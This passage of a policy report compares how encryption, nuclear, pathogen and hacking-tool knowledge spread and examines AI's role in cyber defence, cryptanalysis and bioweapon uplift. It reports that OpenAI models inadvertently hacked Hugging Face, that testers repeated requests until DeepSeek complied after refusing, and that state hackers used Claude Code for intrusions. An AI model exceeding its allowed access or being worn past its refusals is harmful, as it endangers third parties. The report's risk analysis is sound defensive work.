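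A later attack suggests that such skill matters a great deal. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before he could be tried. If the FBI was right, one trained insider did more harm with a few letters than Aum's biological team did in five years.

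The evidence for a skill barrier is fairly strong, but it comes from a handful of groups. Danzig and colleagues also warned against treating Aum's failure as typical. Aum's chemists did much better than its biologists, and a group that survives its early mistakes can learn from them. The barrier would fall if equipment became easier to use, or if an AI model or some other substitute for an experienced colleague could supply the missing skill.

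### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was a program the NSA used to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It could take over a vulnerable machine across a network without a password or any mistake by the user. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had kept the flaw secret for more than five years. Some officials had worried about what would happen if the tool leaked, but they also valued the intelligence it produced.

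Officials had predicted far more harm than followed. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that could derail trains, contaminate water and kill many people.

After the NSA learned that someone had stolen its hacking tool EternalBlue, it told Microsoft about the flaw the tool exploited. Microsoft released a patch for it on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

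WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, and the National Audit Office estimated that they cancelled around 19,000 appointments. The disruption might have been worse if Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, had not noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. When he registered the address, most copies stopped spreading. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Saira Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) found no significant rise in deaths at infected hospitals.

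NotPetya followed on 27 June. The American and British governments said Russian military intelligence had planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did. Many victims had not installed it because they feared that an update would break other software, or because nobody was responsible for doing so. Patching alone would not have stopped NotPetya, which also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter patched ones on the same network.

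The leak clearly contributed to WannaCry, which depended on EternalBlue to spread. It contributed less to NotPetya, which could also spread in other ways. The NSA's long silence also contributed, because if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, most computers would probably have had the patch by 2017. What the agency learned by keeping the flaw secret is unknown.

Keeping a tool secret also becomes less effective with time, because other people may find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of them each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used different data and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. If the rate is constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five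 years is

1 − (1 − *r*)⁵

where *r* is the yearly rate. That gives about 25 per cent with RAND's estimate and 56 to 67 per cent with the higher ones. A rival can also learn from an attack. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of some NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs, and suggested that it may have copied them from attacks it had observed.

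### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe's account of publication and misuse predicts that disclosing a software flaw should help both sides. Studies of real flaws agree.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) examined how quickly companies fixed flaws in their products. Public disclosure of a flaw made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies had less reason to hurry while only a few people knew about a flaw.

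Disclosure also speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws researchers published at once with flaws they first reported privately. Attacks on the flaws published at once began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, though the total number of attacks did not change. This supports a short private warning before publication.

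A patch can reveal a flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang recorded attacks on computers set up as bait. Attacks fell after a company patched a flaw that was already public, but jumped and then gradually declined after it patched a secret one.

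Software flaws can also be dangerous while they are secret. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks went on for 312 days on average and were mostly aimed at a few chosen targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose, in some cases by a factor of 100,000, and they could reach anyone who had not installed the patch.

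These studies don't support a single verdict on disclosure, partly because researchers tend to choose what to publish. For example, they might disclose a flaw immediately if a company has ignored them, and that company might have been slow to protect its customers anyway. But the results fit EternalBlue well. Its leak gave opportunistic attackers a tool they could not have built, and people who patched quickly lost little.

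### What separates the cases

Four characteristics help explain why diffusion had such different effects.

| Technology | Material bottleneck | Speed of defence | Worst-case harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | None | Protects users as soon as they install it | Indirect, by hiding an attack | Code can't be recalled |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | No reliable defence, only deterrence | Possibly billions of deaths | States can dismantle weapons and guard materials |
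| Dangerous pathogens | Partial, through samples and equipment | Usually months or years for a new vaccine | Millions of deaths or more | Neither a publication nor an epidemic can be recalled |
| Hacking tools | None | Days or weeks to write a patch, often months to install it | Loss of essential services | Code can't be recalled, but patches make it less useful |

Whether a technology depends on a hard-to-get physical material best explains whether controls on it worked. Inspectors can measure uranium and look for the plants that enrich it. Vermeer finds that ideas and software are far harder to govern than physical things, and that effective controls usually focus on physical things. Encryption required no such material for export officials to guard, and the NSA could not get EternalBlue back once it had leaked.

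How much a failure of controls matters depends largely on how quickly people can defend themselves and how bad the worst case is. When the hacking tool EternalBlue leaked, a patch already existed, and the tool became less dangerous with each computer that installed the patch. No government can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. Governments were using Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the first cases, which was exceptionally fast, but millions of people had already died.

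Encryption is therefore unusual among these technologies. It spread as easily as the hacking tools, but it protected its users at once and could cause mass death only indirectly. Information about pathogens spreads almost as easily as software, but defences against them can take nearly as long as building a factory. The main barrier to their misuse has been the skill required, and no treaty guarantees that this will remain a barrier.

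This comparison can suggest questions about a new technology, but it can't predict much. With four technologies and four characteristics, almost any pattern will seem to have an explanation.

### The histories nobody survived to write

The choice of cases is also biased. Vermeer selected nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI. Such cases are famous, usually because a technology spread widely or somebody fought hard to stop it. Technologies that researchers quietly abandoned leave less of a record, so successful restraint may be more common than it looks.

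Catastrophes create a deeper bias, because they reduce the number of people left to study them. Suppose there was an even chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and today, and that a war would have left one-fifth as many historians as there would be without one. Across many such histories, half would include a war, but five out of six historians would live in a world that had avoided one. Those historians could easily conclude that nuclear weapons were safer than they were. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a paper of that name.

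Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the fact that only survivors can study the record. Some argue that our survival is still evidence of low risk, because a dangerous world would more often have left nobody to study it. Either way, the problem is small for encryption and hacking tools, since nearly everyone would survive even a very bad failure. It is largest for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which could do the most harm, so the absence of a past catastrophe is least reassuring for them.

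Near misses, such as the false alarm of 1979 and Aum's harmless anthrax, are less affected, because people survive to describe them. But the armies, laboratories and companies involved often have reasons to keep them secret, so more have probably happened than are publicly known.

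## AI in computer attack and defence

Hacking tools are the closest match to encryption among the technologies that governments have tried to contain, because both are software that anyone can copy. But making good hacking tools used to require rare skill. AI models now supply part of that skill, and in 2026 they also began to find weaknesses in ciphers themselves.

### One skill for both sides

A company that trains a model to find software flaws for defenders has also trained it to find them for attackers, because both start with the same work. They search a program's code for a mistake, such as a place where it accepts more data than it has room to store. Then they write an input that triggers the mistake and see whether it gives an outsider control. Defenders need this working attack to prove that the flaw is real and to judge how urgent it is. The work differs only after that, when the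 defender writes a patch and the attacker breaks into somebody's computer.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, made this problem urgent. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model could find and exploit flaws without human help in almost every piece of software that researchers tried it on. The software included several widely used encryption libraries, where programmers had made mistakes in implementing sound ciphers.

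Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for flaws suggests that defenders eventually gain if both sides search much harder. But the model treats a flaw as closed once a defender finds it. In practice, the flaw stays open on each computer until someone installs the patch, and the patch can reveal the flaw to attackers. Better searching by both sides therefore makes the time between a patch's release and its installation more important.

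### Patch delay and exploit delay

Two reports from before Mythos Preview give rough figures for this race. The security company Mandiant, in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), studied flaws that attackers exploited in 2023 and put the average time from patch to exploitation at five days. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in equipment at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organizations fully fixed just over half of these flaws during the year, and those fixes took a median of 32 days.

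Suppose that half the affected computers get a patch within *m* days, half of the rest within another *m* days, and so on. If a working attack appears *e* days after the patch, the share of computers still open to it is 2^(−*e*/*m*). The average time each computer then spends exposed, counting those already patched as zero, is

exposure = (*m* / ln 2) × 2^(−*e*/*m*) days

| Time for half to patch | Attack appears after | Still unpatched by then | Average exposure |
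|---|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 5 days | 90% | 41 days |
| 32 days | 1 day | 98% | 45 days |
| 8 days | 5 days | 65% | 7 days |
| 8 days | 1 day | 92% | 11 days |

Attackers gain little by cutting their delay from five days to one, because few computers have the patch by the fifth day. Defenders who patch four times as fast cut exposure by about three-quarters, even if attackers speed up too. But AI may increase the number of flaws that attackers bother to exploit. If that number rose fourfold, total exposure would return to its original level.

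The example is optimistic because it leaves out computers that never get the patch and attacks that come before the patch exists. Mandiant found that attackers had exploited more than two-thirds of the 138 flaws in its study before a patch existed. AI can help defenders find such flaws before attackers do and write the patches, but it helps much less when a hospital can't switch off a scanner to update it.

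### How far open-weight models trail

The developer of a closed model can choose who uses it, watch for misuse and withdraw access, which nobody can do for every copy of an open-weight model. Defenders with the best closed models therefore have a head start only until open-weight models catch up.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the length of that head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. One test used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. A technically minded novice could usually do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

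The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

| Open-weight model | Test | Compared with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
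| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek's model did worse on the network attack. In unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

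The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers repeated the request until it complied.

When models improve quickly, one that is a few months behind can be much less capable. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the computer-security tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to a little over half as long.

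Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that the July estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. If the lag stayed the same, the head start that began in April would have ended between August and November.

### What defenders did with early access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to its Mythos Preview model only to selected companies and to groups that maintain widely used free software, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Mozilla reported that month that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. A previous release had fixed 22 flaws found by an earlier Anthropic model.

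This is good evidence that early access can lead to repairs on a large scale, though a count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Firefox is also a favourable case, because Mozilla writes the patches itself and most users' copies install them automatically. Anthropic reported in July that models were finding so many flaws that people struggled to sort, confirm and fix them all. An organization with early access can still lack the staff to benefit from it.

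OpenAI took a similar approach in September with its Astra model. It said the model had reached a "critical" level of ability in computer security and planned a broad release, but at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the restrictions hold, this approach gives defenders a head start while letting most customers use a model for other work.

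Attackers have used AI in real intrusions too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model's output also included false reports of working passwords, which slowed the attackers down. Such reports by companies are a poor measure of total use, because a company can detect misuse of its own service but nobody has the same view of attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

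On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations published an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would grow in number and complexity in the coming months. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the letter's warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The signatories asked organizations to make defence an immediate priority for their leaders and to fix existing weaknesses in their software. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories also asked governments to coordinate warnings, and leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access, money and training.

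Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they had a commercial interest in the warning. But AISI, which sells neither, reached a similar view of the time available. The signatories also claim, more hopefully, that AI lets defenders fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. That is plausible for old software, which has a limited number of flaws and fewer after each repair. It is less plausible for new software if AI also helps programmers write code faster than anyone checks it.

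Even a closed model can cause harm through its own actions. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

### Attacks on HAWK and AES

A programmer can repair a coding mistake in an encryption library without changing the cipher, but a mathematical weakness in the cipher itself can force everyone who uses it to switch to another. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced two results concerning mathematical weaknesses, both from Mythos Preview.

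One concerned HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break RSA and most other public-key methods now in use. The US standards institute, NIST, has therefore been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. It published the first standards in 2024 and was considering HAWK as another. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

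HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the grid if it could be found efficiently, but nobody knew whether that was possible for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the crucial idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it. The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and check, and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on managing the project.

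For HAWK's smallest version, the attack cuts the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still too hard to break, but they would need keys twice as long to give the security their designers intended. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so longer keys remove much of the reason to choose it.

In the other result, Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version of AES-128. The full cipher has ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. The older attack stored a huge table of partial calculations, then had to try 256 possible values of one unknown quantity when looking up entries. The model found a way to calculate a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256 values. Each fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other improvements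 the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

Nobody could carry out even the improved attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion billion messages a second, that would take about 1.3 million years. The attack does not affect the full ten-round cipher.

Other experiments made attacks on some weakened ciphers practical. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full 24-round cipher remains unbroken.

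Public review was finding such weaknesses before AI. Researchers had broken SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, in an hour on a laptop. The larger change is in the skill and time needed to find them. The AES attack took the model about a week, with only a few short prompts from a researcher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it on a small key to see whether it works. If AI produces many attacks that need too much computation to run, cryptographers may have trouble checking all the claims about the ciphers they depend on.

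### The RSA records

From 2020 until September 2026, the largest number publicly factored from the RSA challenge, a list of test numbers for codebreakers, was 829 bits long. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored one of 862 bits with the help of the company's Devin programming agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits using Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and ran it on idle machines.

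Neither record needed a new mathematical attack. For the best published method, the work of factoring a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large collections of graphics processors, which is believable given a 30-fold difference. A 2,048-bit number, the usual size on the internet today, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. The records are therefore a reason to replace old 1,024-bit keys, but longer keys are in little danger unless someone finds a better method.

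### Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published more results, on lattices like those behind NIST's new standards. The two main standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Anthropic had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the underlying problems as the lattices grow very large. A panel of outside cryptographers assessed the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

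For lattices of a fixed rank (the number of blocks they consist of), the attack takes roughly *n*^(*c* × log₂ *n*) steps, where *n* is the size of each block and *c* is a constant. The standards use *n* = 256, so the attack takes about 2^(64*c*) steps. This would be alarming if *c* were small, but CIRG calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even they are hopeless. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It also wanted more alternatives based on different mathematics, in case someone improves the attack.

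CIRG mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices, which are slightly faster and need no quantum computer. The attacks follow from OpenAI's disproof of a long-standing conjecture about how hard some computing problems are. Nobody has reported that they threaten the standards in practice.

Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies announced a different discovery. They said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,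 separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the methods affected, say how the attacks worked or give exact dates of discovery. They promised to restrict access to the findings and to add safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

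Specialists tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance. The agency told operators to look for several older methods, including most elliptic curves, which do the same jobs as RSA with shorter keys. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), noted that the list included the 256-bit curves that protect much of the web but left out RSA, and concluded that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already required larger curves or long RSA keys. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin leaned towards Valsorda's interpretation in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Hurst's objection is a good one, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

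The joint statement said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The NSA's guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet, so the agency probably does not think such keys are broken. Nobody has publicly reported a practical attack on full AES. A phone that uses AES to encrypt stored files therefore does not face the same risk as a web connection that uses an elliptic curve to agree on its key.

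### Whom the companies told

In 2026 AI companies used very different forms of disclosure, depending on how many people relied on the cipher.

| Finding | Who heard first | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | HAWK's designers in June, and US officials and companies before publication | Full method and working code on 28 July |
| Lattice attack | Outside cryptographers on 16 November, and the US government | Full papers on 30 November |
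| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | US government | That they exist, but not which methods they affect |

Full publication was sensible for HAWK, since nobody used it and other designers could learn from the attack. Withholding the method makes more sense when billions of connections may depend on the cipher. But keeping the cipher's name secret caused confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of online speculation that banks and large parts of the internet might be days from disaster. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That is broader than Valsorda's reading, so organizations without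 a briefing could not tell which systems to replace first.

Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. The NSA's list gave attackers some of the same clues it gave Valsorda. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months and have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find them too. The companies argued that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such work, so legitimate research should not be slowed.

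Another risk of telling the government first is that it may keep a weakness secret for its own use. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it kept the flaw behind EternalBlue to itself for years. This time it publicly urged people to replace the affected systems, which suggests that it put defence first. But the companies haven't said when they reported the weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell how long the agency waited before warning the public.

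### How fast systems can change

Ciphers would be hard to replace within the defender-first window in Commey's model, because two computers can switch to a new cipher only if both support it, and some equipment can't be updated at all.

Major browsers, most web servers, Signal and Apple's iMessage already supported ML-KEM before the December warning, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). Many of these systems use it alongside elliptic-curve cryptography, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA had discouraged such combinations but allowed them in its December guidance, which Valsorda took as a sign of how much the agency wanted people to hurry.

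Digital signatures are further behind. A computer that accepts both old and new signatures remains vulnerable because an attacker can forge an old one. It becomes safe only when it stops trusting every old key, and its owner can't make that change until everyone it communicates with has switched to the new signatures. The export-grade options that left websites open to FREAK and Logjam survived for much the same reason.

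Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline for switching to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Google's target is 2029. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order from June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead gives 2030 as the new deadline for the whole federal transition. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use post-quantum methods.

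If two of the richest technology companies need several months for an emergency change, a small hospital or water company will probably need years. The early warning is therefore most useful to organizations that have the staff and money to act on it. Most others depend on Apple, Google, Microsoft and similar companies to change the software they use, as happened with HTTPS. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large companies, including those three, said on 2 December that they were working to help organizations make the change.

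### Traffic already recorded

A new cipher protects only what people send after they adopt it. Spies can store encrypted traffic now and read it once they can break the key exchange, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting it for this purpose. Suppose a ministry switches in mid-2027 and needs each message to stay secret for 20 years. If someone has recorded its earlier traffic, an attack on the old key exchange that becomes practical before mid-2047 will expose messages that still matter.

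Signatures don't have quite the same problem. Someone who learns in 2035 how to forge an old signature can't use it to install malicious software in 2026. The danger is to systems that still accept the old method in 2035, and their owners can replace it.

How much the recorded traffic matters depends on whose it is. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much care whether anyone can read his Amazon purchases by then. Diplomats, informants and weapons designers have more reason to worry. If the new weaknesses lead to a practical attack on the methods that protected their messages, early disclosure will have helped protect only the messages they sent after switching methods.

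## AI and biological weapons

Defending against a new disease takes many more steps than updating software. Doctors have to notice the disease, researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, and factories and clinics have to supply it to whole populations. A single successful attack could kill a great many people in the meantime, so the encryption record is least reassuring here.

### Why biological defence is slow

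Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine on record. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days. The first volunteer received it in March. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

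Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days. To see what even that would mean, suppose that 100 people have caught a disease when work on a vaccine begins, and that the total doubles every week. After *t* days the total is

100 × 2^(*t*/7)

This gives about two million infections after 100 days. At the same rate, the disease would run out of people to infect in about six months, long before a vaccine would arrive on the Covid-19 timetable. Real epidemics slow down because people avoid one another and some become immune, but keeping people apart can mean closing schools and businesses.

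In this example, detecting the outbreak 30 days sooner means about one-twentieth as many infections when the response begins. Health agencies test sewage and samples from air travellers for early warning, but they mostly look for diseases they already know about. Governments can also prepare for known threats. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but no government can stockpile a vaccine for a disease that has not yet appeared.

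### Computer tasks and written plans

Researchers who study AI and biological weapons try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. They usually test it with harmless tasks that require similar knowledge or skill.

The largest effects come from work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covered 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did programming tasks, either with AI or without it. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three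 of the four tests that had expert scores, they also beat experts who had used only the internet.

The scores behind the multiplier were low. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter article, accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. But the models alone often scored higher than the people using them, so people could improve further by learning to use the models better.

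Written plans come somewhat closer to a real attack. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the company ran before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, in November. Twenty people with no scientific training each had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but most of that gap came from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56.

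The trial can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because it had no group working without AI. The company also called the high score an outlier, which is fair when comparing averages, but if one capable person could cause a catastrophe, a trial should look for outliers too. Still, a high score for a written plan doesn't show that the plan would work.

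Experts may gain more from AI than novices. In a small trial that Anthropic ran for its Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they used AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

### Performance in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit Active Site. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters.

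Participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working with a harmless virus on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. Four of the AI users (5.2 per cent) and five of the others (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result.

AI users did do better on some smaller measures. In one core task, growing cells, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

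| Trial | Participants | Work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Written plan | Another AI model | 17 scored zero |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

The laboratory trial was too small to be very reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. And it excluded people with more training, who might have made better use of AI.

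The trial's results are consistent with earlier research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that previous controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models helped much beyond what people could already do with the internet. Test scores had suggested that models would help more. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's organizers published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026).

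### Bad advice or lack of skill?

One explanation for the gap is that novices lack tacit skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a paper for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. In one step, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

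That raises the success rate for the practical part from 21 per cent to 41 per cent. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose correctly were probably more careful than the rest. Even so, lack of skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with today's models, though only a new trial could show how much has changed.

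### Removing the safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude model for research that could have supported weapons development. The company blocked the chats voluntarily. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the United States has no legal safeguards against such use. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have known.

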